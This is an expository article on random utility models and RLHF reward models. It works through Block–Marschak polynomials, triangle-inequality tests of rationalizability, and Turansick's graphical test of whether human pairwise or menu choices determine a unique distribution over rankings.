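# Do human choices determine a unique reward function? Testing the uniqueness of random utility models fitted to pairwise comparisons

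## Random utility, reward models and three meanings of a unique reward

In a random utility model, a person always chooses the available option with the highest utility, as in the textbook theory of rational choice. But the utilities vary randomly between occasions, so the same person can face the same options twice and choose differently. The idea goes back to nineteenth-century psychophysics, the experimental study of how people judge sensations. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, developed it into a general theory of choice. Economists have since used it to forecast how people will travel to work and to estimate what they would pay for a shorter journey.

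Developers of language models now rely on a special case. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives every response a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If several quite different scorings fit the comparisons equally well, the comparisons alone do not determine which one is used to train the language model.

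### Rankings and choice probabilities

Alternatives are the options a person chooses among. In reward modelling, an alternative is a response to a prompt. A menu is the set of alternatives on offer on one occasion, and a pairwise comparison is a menu of two. The choice probability of an alternative is the probability that people choose it from a given menu. A ranking is a strict ordering of all the alternatives from best to worst.

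Suppose a prompt asks how mortgages work, and the possible responses are a brief answer (a), a detailed one (b) and a jokey one (c). Each annotator comparing them already has one of three rankings in mind, and picks whichever of the offered responses they rank highest.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability | Choice from {a, b} | Choice from {b, c} | Choice from {a, c} | Choice from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
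| a, b, c | 0.5 | a | b | a | a |
| b, c, a | 0.3 | b | b | c | b |
| c, a, b | 0.2 | a | c | c | c |

Adding up the rows gives the choice probabilities. Response a beats b under the rankings with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, so people choose a from {a, b} with probability 0.7. Similarly, b beats c with probability 0.8, and a beats c with probability 0.5. From the full menu, people choose a with probability 0.5, b with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.2. Choices vary only because different rankings apply, not because anyone is confused or inconsistent.

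Turansick (2022), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, writes the same rule for any finite set of alternatives. If ν(π) is the probability of the ranking π, then the probability of choosing x from the menu A is

P(x, A) = the sum of ν(π) over all rankings π that put x above everything else in A.

A distribution ν that reproduces a given set of choice probabilities is a representation of them, and its support is the set of rankings to which it gives positive probability. Choice probabilities are rationalizable if they have at least one representation. Turansick works with complete data, meaning choice probabilities for every non-empty menu, whereas reward models are mostly fitted to pairs. As the number of responses increases, the number of menus grows much faster than the number of pairs. Four responses make 6 pairs, 11 menus of two or more and 24 rankings, while ten responses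 make 45 pairs, 1,013 such menus and more than 3.6 million rankings.

The rule for P(x, A) contains no utilities. Block and Marschak proved that any choice probabilities produced by random utilities can also be produced by a probability distribution over rankings, and vice versa. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, extends this result to tasks where people pick both the best and the worst alternative. To get from utilities to rankings, we can draw a utility for each alternative, sort the alternatives by utility, and record how often each order occurs, provided ties have probability zero. To go the other way, we can draw a ranking of three alternatives and assign the utilities 3, 2 and 1 from the top down. The utilities 100, 2 and 1 would produce the same choices, because the choice depends only on which utility is larger. Choice probabilities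 alone therefore never determine the size of anyone's utilities, and whatever a reward model implies about size comes from some further assumption.

The source of the randomness has also long been ambiguous. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, recount that Block and Marschak had in mind a single person who repeats the same choice, and that the economist Daniel McFadden later reread the model as a population of people with different tastes who each choose once. McFadden argued that the two readings are formally equivalent, and they are for predicting choices. The 0.5 in the table may mean that half the annotators like brevity best, or that every annotator does half the time. The difference matters when deciding what a reward model ought to recover, because averaging out one person's wavering is not the same as averaging out a disagreement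 between two people.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Most reward models assume a good deal more than a distribution over rankings. They give each response y to a prompt x a fixed reward r(x, y), and treat each comparison as that reward plus noise. In the standard version, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, the noise terms are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use for the largest of many random quantities. The annotator prefers y to y′ when y has the higher total of reward and noise. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, and this gives the Bradley–Terry model:

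P(y over y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The log odds of choosing y over y′ equal the difference between their rewards. If the difference is 0, each is chosen half the time. If it is 1, y is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it is 2, about 88%.

The function σ is one possible link function, the assumed rule that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) allows any increasing function F with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), and each corresponds to a different assumption about the noise. The assumption affects the rewards. Under the logistic link, a 70% win rate means a reward gap of 0.85 and a 90% win rate means a gap of 2.20. If the link is the standard normal distribution function, the gaps are 0.52 and 1.28. Rescaling can't turn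 one pair of gaps into the other, because the larger gap is 2.6 times the smaller under the logistic link and 2.4 times under the normal one.

For a sense of what the data look like, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on language models' answers. The prompt asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is worth checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Developers then look for the reward function that minimises the sum, over all comparisons in the dataset, of

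log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. This comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the current reward function scores GPT-4's answer 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. In the second case, the next parameter update tends to narrow the gap.

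### Existence, uniqueness and sampling error

A low loss leaves several questions open, and people easily run them together.

Representability concerns whether any model of a given kind can reproduce the choice probabilities, so it depends on the kind of model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with cyclic win rates, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these win rates requires a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences would have to add up to 3 log 2. But r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) add up to zero whatever the rewards are, so no reward function fits. A distribution over rankings can reproduce the same win rates by giving each of the three rankings in the table above a probability of one third.

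A model is identified if it is the only one of its kind that fits the exact choice probabilities, which we would know only with unlimited data. Adding 5 to every reward leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so a Bradley–Terry reward is unique at best up to an additive constant. Zeng and colleagues remove that freedom by fixing the reward of one reference response. For distributions over rankings of four or more alternatives, even complete data are generally consistent with more than one distribution, as *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes in summarising the field, though Turansick found the exact conditions under which only one fits.

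Estimates are uncertain because samples are limited. If 100 annotators compare a with b and 70 choose a, the estimated reward gap is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.45 to 1.3. If 7,000 out of 10,000 choose a, the interval shrinks to about 0.80 to 0.89. More labels reduce this uncertainty, but they can't fix a failure of identification, where two models predict the same win rates and no number of labels can distinguish them. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, separates identification from estimation for a fixed, finite set of items. The data can determine the items' Bradley–Terry utilities up to a constant only if chains of comparisons link the items. When they do, the estimates approach the true values given enough data.

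### What "the reward function" may refer to

Someone who asks whether human choices determine a unique reward function could have any of three objects in mind.

A unique reward can mean a unique distribution over rankings. This meaning requires the weakest assumption of the three, that each choice follows some ranking. The distribution doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, so it isn't strictly a reward function, but the uniqueness theorems of choice theory are about it.

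Reward-model training instead produces a scalar reward under an assumed link function. That reward may be unique given the link, but the comparisons may fit another link just as well.

The reward can also mean mean utility. Halpern and colleagues suppose that each annotator i has their own reward function r_i, and define the welfare of a response y as the average of r_i(y) over the population. This is probably closest to what people hope for when they say a reward model captures human preferences.

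Any of these can be unique while another is not. In the example with win rates of 2/3, the distribution over rankings is unique even though no Bradley–Terry reward exists. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a". Their probabilities add up to 2, so every ranking with positive probability must satisfy exactly two of them. Only the rankings in the table do, and the win rates force them to be equally likely. If every pair instead splits 50–50, the Bradley–Terry reward is unique up to a constant and gives all three responses the same value, but more than one distribution over rankings fits. Half the annotators could hold the ranking a, b, c and half its reverse, or all six rankings could be equally common.

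Even with only two responses, the data may not determine mean utility. Halpern and colleagues show that unless the link function is linear, populations with the same win rate can have different mean utilities. Suppose each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. If all of them are indifferent between y and y′, the win rate is 50% and the mean utilities are equal. Now suppose instead that a fifth of them choose y 90% of the time and the rest choose it 40% of the time. The pooled win rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is again 50%. But the utility gaps are 2.20 for the first group and −0.41 for the second, which average to about 0.1 in favour of y. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives the two responses equal rewards in both populations.

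Mean utility also assumes that annotators have settled utilities and express them in their labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this as an assumption of the usual procedure, which also assumes that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons from many people estimate a single score that depends on how developers sampled the pairs, which label model they assumed and which loss they minimised, so the score is not a neutral "human preference".

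The first check is whether any distribution over rankings fits the choices, since asking whether only one fits makes little sense otherwise. With choices from every menu, an analyst can then test uniqueness on the choice probabilities or on a distribution already fitted to them. Restricting the allowed preferences can sometimes guarantee uniqueness in advance. With pairs alone, there are three separate questions: what the comparisons determine about rankings, what they determine about a Bradley–Terry reward, and whether that reward matches anyone's mean utility. The last steps are to account for sampling error, to ask whether the remaining ambiguity would change the trained language model, and, if it would, to find which extra data would reduce it.

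## Checking that some random utility model fits the data

A distribution over rankings can account for a lot of variation in people's choices, but not for every pattern. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the brief answer about mortgages (a) over the detailed one (b), and 75% choose a when the jokey answer (c) is also available. Everyone who ranks a above both b and c also ranks it above b, so under a random utility model, adding c cannot increase a's share. No such model fits these data, so there is no representation to test for uniqueness.

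### Block–Marschak polynomials

Under this rule, which economists call regularity, adding an alternative to a menu never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. With three alternatives and complete data, regularity is the only condition to check. With four, choice probabilities can satisfy regularity and still not fit any random utility model. Suppose annotators choose a from {a, b} half the time. Adding either c or d alone lowers the share of a to 45%, and adding both lowers it to 30%. The drop from adding c means that 5% of annotators rank c above a and a above b, and the drop from adding d means that 5% rank d above a and a above b. Adding both can't make anyone else switch from a, so its share should be at least 40%.

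Block and Marschak found signed sums of choice probabilities that detect such failures. For an alternative x in a set A, the Block–Marschak polynomial is

q(x, A) = the sum of (−1)^|B∖A| P(x, B) over all menus B that contain A,

where |B∖A| is the number of alternatives in B but not in A. The sum starts with the probability of choosing x from A, subtracts its probability in each menu with one more alternative, adds back its probability in each menu with two more, and so on. In the example with four responses, q(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.3 = −0.1.

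If the choices come from a distribution over rankings, q(x, A) is the probability that x ranks first in A and below everything outside A. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) gives a short derivation. For any ranking, let B be the set containing x and everything ranked below it. Then x is chosen from A exactly when B contains A, so P(x, A) is the sum of q(x, B) over all B that contain A. Solving these equations for q, starting with the largest menu, gives the alternating sum above.

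For the three annotator rankings in the mortgage example (a, b, c with probability 0.5; b, c, a with 0.3; c, a, b with 0.2), the polynomials are:

| Set A | q(a, A) | q(b, A) | q(c, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| {a, b} | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | |
| {b, c} | | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| {a, c} | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| x alone | 1 − 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

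For instance, q(a, {a, b}) is the probability of the ranking c, a, b, because it is the only one of the three rankings that puts a above b and below c. The last row gives the probability that each response comes last.

Under a random utility model, every Block–Marschak polynomial is a probability, so a negative one rules out random utility. The mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if none of the polynomials is negative, some random utility model fits the complete choice probabilities.

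### Triangle inequalities for pairs

Pairwise comparisons aren't enough to compute these polynomials, because even q(a, {a, b}) depends on how often people choose a from larger menus. Turansick (2025), in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models*, points out that Falmagne's condition by itself places no restriction on data that cover only pairs.

A different condition does. Write p(a, b) for the probability that people choose a from {a, b}. Since a ranking can satisfy at most two of "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a", averaging over rankings gives the triangle inequality:

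p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) ≤ 2.

If each of these win rates is 0.7, they add up to 2.1 and no random utility model fits. If each is 0.6, they add up to 1.8, and one does. Give the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b a probability of 4/15 each, and their three reversals 1/15 each. A majority then prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a, although every individual choice follows a ranking. (No Bradley–Terry reward fits even this milder cycle.)

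Win rates can also give a consistent majority ranking without fitting any random utility model. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine an academic adviser who chooses meeting place A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices rank the places A, B, C. But any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, and each of those happens only 10% of the time. Under a random utility model, C can therefore rank above A at most 20% of the time, so the adviser should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

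With up to five alternatives, checking the triangle inequality for every cycle of three is enough. With six or more, win rates can satisfy all of these inequalities even though no random utility model fits them. The last column of the table shows how many inequalities a complete check needs, including the trivial ones that keep probabilities from being negative. The counts come from *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015).

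| Alternatives | Rankings | Block–Marschak polynomials | Inequalities for pairwise data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 192 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 448 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 1,024 | at least 488,602,996 |

Like the triangle inequality, each of these inequalities puts a weight on each comparison and limits the weighted sum of win rates to the highest total that a single ranking can achieve. Finding that total is the linear ordering problem, a well-known hard problem in combinatorial optimisation. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) uses this problem to prove that deciding whether choice probabilities are rationalizable is NP-hard in general. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding this would therefore show that P = NP. Doignon and Rexhep note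 that a complete list of inequalities whose length grew only polynomially with the number of alternatives would also show this.

Some datasets pass this check however their annotators behave. If a dataset has only one pair of responses per prompt, some random utility model fits any win rates. The same is true if annotators compare a with b and b with c but never a with c, because any combination of winners then agrees with some ranking. The check can fail only if the comparisons form a closed loop, such as a with b, b with c, and c with a.

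### Running the check

The most direct method is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of all the rankings. These must be non-negative and reproduce every observed choice probability, so the program has a solution exactly when some random utility model fits the data. But there can be too many rankings to handle. For 13 alternatives, Chang and colleagues calculate that storing the rankings alone takes about 60.7 gigabytes, at one bit per pairwise comparison.

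Real data also contain sampling error, so observed frequencies may not fit exactly even when people do follow a random utility model. In 2018 the economists Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye published a test that allows for this error. They designed it for shoppers facing different prices, but it also works for choices from menus. The analyst finds the rationalizable choice probabilities closest to the observed frequencies and measures the squared distance between them. If the distance is positive, the analyst simulates many samples to see how large a distance sampling error alone would produce.

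The standard bootstrap, the usual way of simulating samples, is unreliable here. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, explains the difficulty for a closely related test, whose statistic behaves differently when the true probabilities lie on an edge or at a corner of the permitted set. Kitamura and Stoye use a modified bootstrap to handle this.

Sampling error can hide a real violation. Suppose the true win rates around a cycle of three are 0.7 each, so their sum exceeds the limit by 0.1. With 100 independent labels per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.08, so an observed excess of 0.1 could well be due to chance. With 1,000 labels per pair, the standard error falls to about 0.025, and the same excess would be very hard to attribute to chance.

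The analyst must recompute the distance for every simulated sample, often thousands of times, so the computation needs to be fast. Smeulders and colleagues introduced a faster method, column generation, in 2021. It starts with a few rankings and finds the best fit they allow. It then adds another ranking that improves the fit, and repeats until no ranking helps. This saves so much work because a fit needs few rankings. Pairwise win rates among ten alternatives never require more than 46 of the 3.6 million possible rankings. However, finding each new ranking still requires solving a linear ordering problem, which is hard.

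Turansick's test solves for Block–Marschak polynomials instead of rankings, and it includes the polynomials for menus that were not offered. They must be non-negative, reproduce the observed choice probabilities, and imply probabilities that sum to one in every other menu. The data pass if the missing choice probabilities can be filled in without violating Falmagne's condition. With complete data on ten alternatives, this test needs a matrix with 5,120 rows, while Kitamura and Stoye's needs 3,628,800. With 15 alternatives, the row counts are 245,760 and about 1.3 trillion.

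The same unknowns can also represent flows through a network. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues proposed this for pairwise data in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017). Each node is a set of alternatives, and each ranking is a path from the empty set to the full set that adds one alternative at a time, worst first. In November 2026 Chang and colleagues combined this network with column generation. Finding the next ranking then means finding the longest path, and a graphics processor can handle all sets of the same size at once.

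On a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, their method can handle up to 35 alternatives. On randomly generated win rates that no random utility model fits, it took about 15 seconds with 30 alternatives, compared with almost an hour for the fastest earlier method. With 35 alternatives, it took 12 minutes, compared with more than two days. A second algorithm, better suited to data with many larger menus, handles up to 24 alternatives. Both are limited by memory because each extra alternative more than doubles the number of unknowns. For a prompt with five or ten responses, computation is no longer much of an obstacle, and getting enough labels on each pair is likely to be harder.

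### Experiments on people

Much of the laboratory work goes back to a 1969 experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky designed to produce cycles in people's choices. Each of eight students chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. Gambles with higher chances of winning had smaller prizes. Tversky expected people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles had similar chances, and the better expected payoff when the chances clearly differed. Some students' majority choices did cycle, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences. But majority choices can cycle even when every choice follows some ranking, as with the win rates of 0.6.

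Regenwetter and colleagues therefore reanalysed 107 datasets from the literature on intransitive choice, each pooling choices across participants, to test whether a distribution over rankings could explain the data. In 95 of them, the observed proportions fitted a random utility model exactly. Only four of the other 12 deviated significantly at the 5% level, which is no more than chance could produce. They treat this result cautiously because some of the original studies let participants change earlier answers, and the test assumes independent choices.

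Pairwise choices are also a lenient test of random utility. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020) instead collected choices from every menu of two or more lotteries in a set of five. The lotteries were modelled on Tversky's, with prizes updated to 2014 dollars. Each of the 141 participants chose six times from each of the 26 menus, making 156 choices in total. The experiment mixed these with 40 choices among other lotteries so that participants would not simply repeat remembered answers. At the end, each participant played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

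For each participant, the researchers computed a Bayes factor, which measures how much better random utility predicts the choices than a model with unrestricted choice probabilities. The evidence against random utility was strong for four participants, each with a posterior probability below 0.1% that it held. The Bayes factor favoured random utility for 115 of the 141 participants, but for 93 of those the evidence was barely worth mentioning.

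The method partly explains why the support from individual participants is weak. The Bayes factor in favour of random utility is its probability after seeing the data divided by its probability beforehand, and the probability afterwards can't exceed 1. Under the prior that McCausland and colleagues used, random utility had about a 6% chance of holding, so the factor could never exceed about 17. Evidence against random utility has no such limit. Taken together, the participants provide strong evidence that a large majority of them, though not all, satisfied random utility. The same prior gave the triangle inequalities about a 48% chance of holding, so a participant who passes only the pairwise check has passed a much weaker test.

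These results come from lotteries, and other kinds of menu have produced clear violations. The best documented is the asymmetric dominance effect, in which people choose x more often after the menu gains a decoy that is plainly worse than x but not than y. This breaks regularity, as does the jump from 70% to 75% in the mortgage example. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) used tests of random utility to look for choice overload, where a larger menu leaves people worse off, and found strong evidence of it. However, Chang and colleagues could not reject random utility (p = 0.14) in an early pilot dataset from Dean, Ravindran and Stoye with 25 alternatives.

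Chang and colleagues also ran the test on two AI models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model chose 2,000 times from each of 8,807 menus made up from 18 Apple Watches, with the items in random order. Neither model's choices fitted any distribution over rankings. DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer to a fit than GPT-6 Luna, a difference significant at the 10% level. With more than 17 million choices per model, the test would detect even a small departure from random utility. Still, the result is a reason not to assume random utility when AI models replace human annotators.

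### Interpreting a pass or a failure

A rejection means no single distribution over rankings generated the choices, but it doesn't mean people lack stable preferences. Si gives the example of someone who firmly prefers A to B and B to C but finds A and C hard to compare. This person might choose A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time. The sum around the cycle is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which violates the triangle inequality even though the person's underlying order never changes.

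A study's design can also cause a rejection. If one group of annotators compares a with b, another b with c and a third c with a, their pooled win rates can form a cycle of any strength even though each annotator is perfectly consistent. Assigning pairs to annotators at random guards against this.

Passing the test is weak evidence about how anyone makes choices. An annotator might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a half the time, and the reverse the other half. Every pair would split 50–50, so the win rates would pass even though the annotator never has a ranking. The test also assumes, as Regenwetter and colleagues do, that people draw a new preference at random for each choice. Birnbaum (2011) questioned this assumption in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. McCausland and colleagues found evidence against independent, identically distributed choices for only a few of their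 participants. They add that a participant who switched from one random utility model to another midway would still look much like a mixture of the two, so a rejection would still suggest that choices depend on context.

Data can pass this test even when no scalar reward fits them, and this can happen without majorities cycling. In an experiment on snacks that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. A mixture of rankings reproduces all three numbers: 58% of people rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, 23% rank fruit snacks first and M&M's last, and 16% rank fruit snacks first and KitKat last. But if each snack had a single reward, the gap in reward between KitKat and fruit snacks would be the sum of the other two gaps, so KitKat would have to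 beat fruit snacks more than 84% of the time under any increasing link function from rewards to choices.

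## The graphical test of uniqueness, for choices from every menu

If complete choice probabilities pass Falmagne's check, at least one distribution over rankings fits them. The same Block–Marschak polynomials also determine whether there is only one. Turansick tests this by arranging the polynomials in a graph, the probability flow diagram, and looking for pairs of paths that meet and then separate.

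### The probability flow diagram

The construction comes from *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (Fiorini, 2004). As in the network for checking rationalizability, every set of alternatives is a node and every ranking is a path, but here the paths run from the full set at the top to the empty set at the bottom. For each alternative x in a set A, an edge leads from A down to the set A without x. Its weight is q(x, A), the probability that x ranks first in A and below everything outside A. With n alternatives there are 2^n nodes and n·2^(n−1) edges, one for each polynomial that Chang and colleagues count. Four alternatives give 16 nodes and 32 edges.

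Each path removes the best remaining alternative at each step, so the ranking a, b, c is the path {a, b, c} → {b, c} → {c} → ∅. In the mortgage example, the edges with positive weight form three separate paths, one for each annotator ranking. Every edge has weight 0.5 on the path for a, b, c, 0.3 on the path for b, c, a, and 0.2 on the path for c, a, b. The other three edges have weight zero.

The weights form a flow, meaning that the total weight entering each intermediate node equals the total weight leaving it. A ranking passes through a node A if it puts everything outside A above everything in A. It enters by the edge that removes the lowest-ranked alternative outside A and leaves by the edge that removes the highest-ranked alternative in A. Its probability therefore adds equally to the weight entering A and the weight leaving it.

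The analyst can therefore recover a distribution over rankings from the weights. The analyst chooses any path whose edges all have positive weight, assigns its ranking a probability equal to the smallest weight on the path, and subtracts that amount from each of its edges. Inflow still equals outflow everywhere, so any remaining weight again lies on complete paths, and the analyst can repeat the step. Each round reduces at least one edge's weight to zero, so the process ends. The resulting distribution reproduces every polynomial, and therefore every choice probability. Doignon and Saito derive Falmagne's theorem this way, from the standard result that any such flow is a mixture of paths.

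Peeling always produces the same three rankings in the mortgage example, but in other diagrams the result depends on which path the analyst peels off first.

### Fishburn's counterexample

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a simple example in 1998. To put it in terms of annotators, keep the brief answer about mortgages (a) and the detailed one (b), and suppose both are correct. Replace the jokey answer with two wrong ones, a brief answer (c) and a detailed answer (d) that make the same mistake. Everyone prefers both correct answers to both wrong ones. Now compare two populations:

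- In the first, half the annotators hold the ranking a, b, c, d and half hold b, a, d, c.
- In the second, half hold a, b, d, c and half hold b, a, c, d.

In both populations, nobody chooses a wrong answer when a correct one is available. If a menu contains both a and b, each gets half the choices, and if it contains only one of them, that one gets them all. From {c, d}, half choose c and half choose d. The two populations therefore have identical choice probabilities for every menu, and so the same diagram. Eight edges have positive weight:

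| Edge | Weight | Ranking that uses it in the first population | Ranking that uses it in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} → {b, c, d} | 1/2 | a, b, c, d | a, b, d, c |
| {a, b, c, d} → {a, c, d} | 1/2 | b, a, d, c | b, a, c, d |
| {b, c, d} → {c, d} | 1/2 | a, b, c, d | a, b, d, c |
| {a, c, d} → {c, d} | 1/2 | b, a, d, c | b, a, c, d |
| {c, d} → {d} | 1/2 | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, d |
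| {c, d} → {c} | 1/2 | b, a, d, c | a, b, d, c |
| {d} → ∅ | 1/2 | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, d |
| {c} → ∅ | 1/2 | b, a, d, c | a, b, d, c |

Uniqueness fails at the node {c, d}, which has two edges in and two edges out. The weights fix how much probability enters and leaves by each edge, but not how much goes from a given incoming edge to a given outgoing one. An analyst who removes the ranking a, b, c, d first recovers the first population, and one who starts with a, b, d, c recovers the second. Mixtures of the two populations also fit. For any t between 0 and 1/2, the analyst can give a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c probability t each, and the other two rankings 1/2 − t each.

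### Branching paths and the theorem

Turansick proved that every failure of uniqueness has this form, with one generalisation. The theorem needs two definitions.

A path is supported if all its edges have positive weight. A ranking's path can be supported even if nobody holds that ranking. In Fishburn's first population, nobody holds the ranking a, b, d, c, but its path is supported because each of its edges is on the path of a ranking that someone does hold. A ranking has positive probability in some representation exactly when its path is supported.

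Two paths are branching if they reach a common node from different nodes, perhaps continue together for a while, and then leave for different nodes. In Fishburn's example, the shared stretch is the single node {c, d}. It becomes longer if we add a vague answer, e, that everyone ranks below the correct answers and above the wrong ones. Suppose half the annotators rank the answers a, b, e, c, d and half rank them b, a, e, d, c. Their paths meet at {c, d, e}, continue together to {c, d}, and separate there. An even split between a, b, e, d, c and b, a, e, c, d would again produce the same choices. An analyst who checked only for single nodes with two edges in and two out would miss this problem, because {c, d, e} has only one edge out and {c, d} has only one edge in.

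Turansick's theorem then says that rationalizable complete choice probabilities have a unique representation if and only if no two supported paths are branching.

The analyst can apply the test without comparing every pair of paths. After computing the polynomials and checking that none is negative, the analyst deletes the edges with weight zero and goes through the remaining diagram once from top to bottom, marking each node that has at least two edges entering it or an edge entering it from a marked node. The representation is unique if and only if no marked node has two or more edges leaving it. Even for ten alternatives, this means going through only a few thousand edges.

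Collecting the data is a much bigger obstacle, since the test needs choice probabilities for every menu. Turansick regards the theorem mainly as a theoretical tool, because researchers rarely compute Block–Marschak polynomials from real data. Turansick also offers a separate check for distributions researchers have already fitted.

### Why the test works

Suppose first that two supported paths are branching. We can then cut both where they run together and swap their lower parts. In Fishburn's example, this turns a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c into a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d. The new pair uses the same edges as the old pair.

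Let r be the smallest weight on any of these edges, and pick an edge with that weight. At least one old path and at least one new path use it. If the analyst first assigns probability r to that old path and subtracts r from each of its edges, the chosen edge has no weight left, so the new path gets zero probability. If the analyst starts with the new path instead, it gets probability r. Dividing the remaining flow among paths completes the distribution in each case. The two distributions produce the same choice probabilities but assign different probabilities to at least one ranking, so the representation is not unique.

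Doignon and Saito give a geometric version of this. Each ranking by itself produces a list of choice probabilities that are all 0 or 1, and these lists are the corners of the set of all rationalizable choice probabilities. They show that two rankings have branching paths exactly when no edge of this set joins their corners. In Fishburn's example, the four rankings give the corners of a parallelogram, and each population's choice probabilities are at the midpoint of a different diagonal. The diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so the two populations have the same choice probabilities.

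Now suppose that no two supported paths are branching, and follow one of them, P, down from the full set. Other supported paths may leave P at some nodes and join it at others. If one joined P at or above a node where another left, then the upper part of the joining path, the stretch of P between the two nodes and the lower part of the leaving path would form a supported path that branches with P. This would contradict our assumption, so every departure from P comes before every arrival. Between the last departure and the first arrival, P has an edge that no other supported path uses.

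In any representation, the weight of that edge equals the total probability of the rankings that use it. Only one ranking with positive probability uses it, so that ranking's probability must equal the weight. The same argument applies to every supported path, so the probability of every ranking is uniquely determined.

Suppose 40% of annotators have the ranking a, b, c, d, 30% have a, c, b, d, and 30% have b, a, c, d. The paths for these rankings overlap a good deal. The path for b, a, c, d leaves that of a, b, c, d at the full set and rejoins it at {c, d}, while the path for a, c, b, d leaves it at {b, c, d} and rejoins it at {d}. Only the path for a, b, c, d uses the edge from {b, c, d} to {c, d}, so that edge's weight, 0.4, is the ranking's probability. Each of the other two paths also has an edge that no other path uses, with weight 0.3. The distribution is therefore unique.

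### Three alternatives, four alternatives and the logit model

With complete data on up to three alternatives, the random utility model is always unique, as Block and Marschak already knew. Two paths that take different routes can meet only after removing at least two alternatives, and they can separate again only if at least two remain. Branching therefore requires at least four alternatives.

With exactly three options, the analyst can read each ranking's probability off the middle of the diagram. The ranking a, b, c is the only one that uses the edge from {b, c} to {c}, so its probability is q(b, {b, c}), which is 0.5 in the original mortgage example.

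With four responses, uniqueness requires that at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings occur in the population. There are six ways to divide the responses into a top two and a bottom two. For each division, the annotators whose rankings divide the responses that way must all agree on the order of the top two, or all agree on the order of the bottom two, so at most two of the four possible rankings can occur.

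A model with full support, which gives every ranking positive probability, can't meet this condition. McClellon (2015), in *Unique Random Utility Representations*, showed that such models are never unique. For four or more alternatives, this follows from Turansick's theorem, because full support means that every path is supported, including some branching ones. An analyst can apply this result without knowing how the choices arose, since more than one distribution over rankings fits whenever all the Block–Marschak polynomials are strictly positive.

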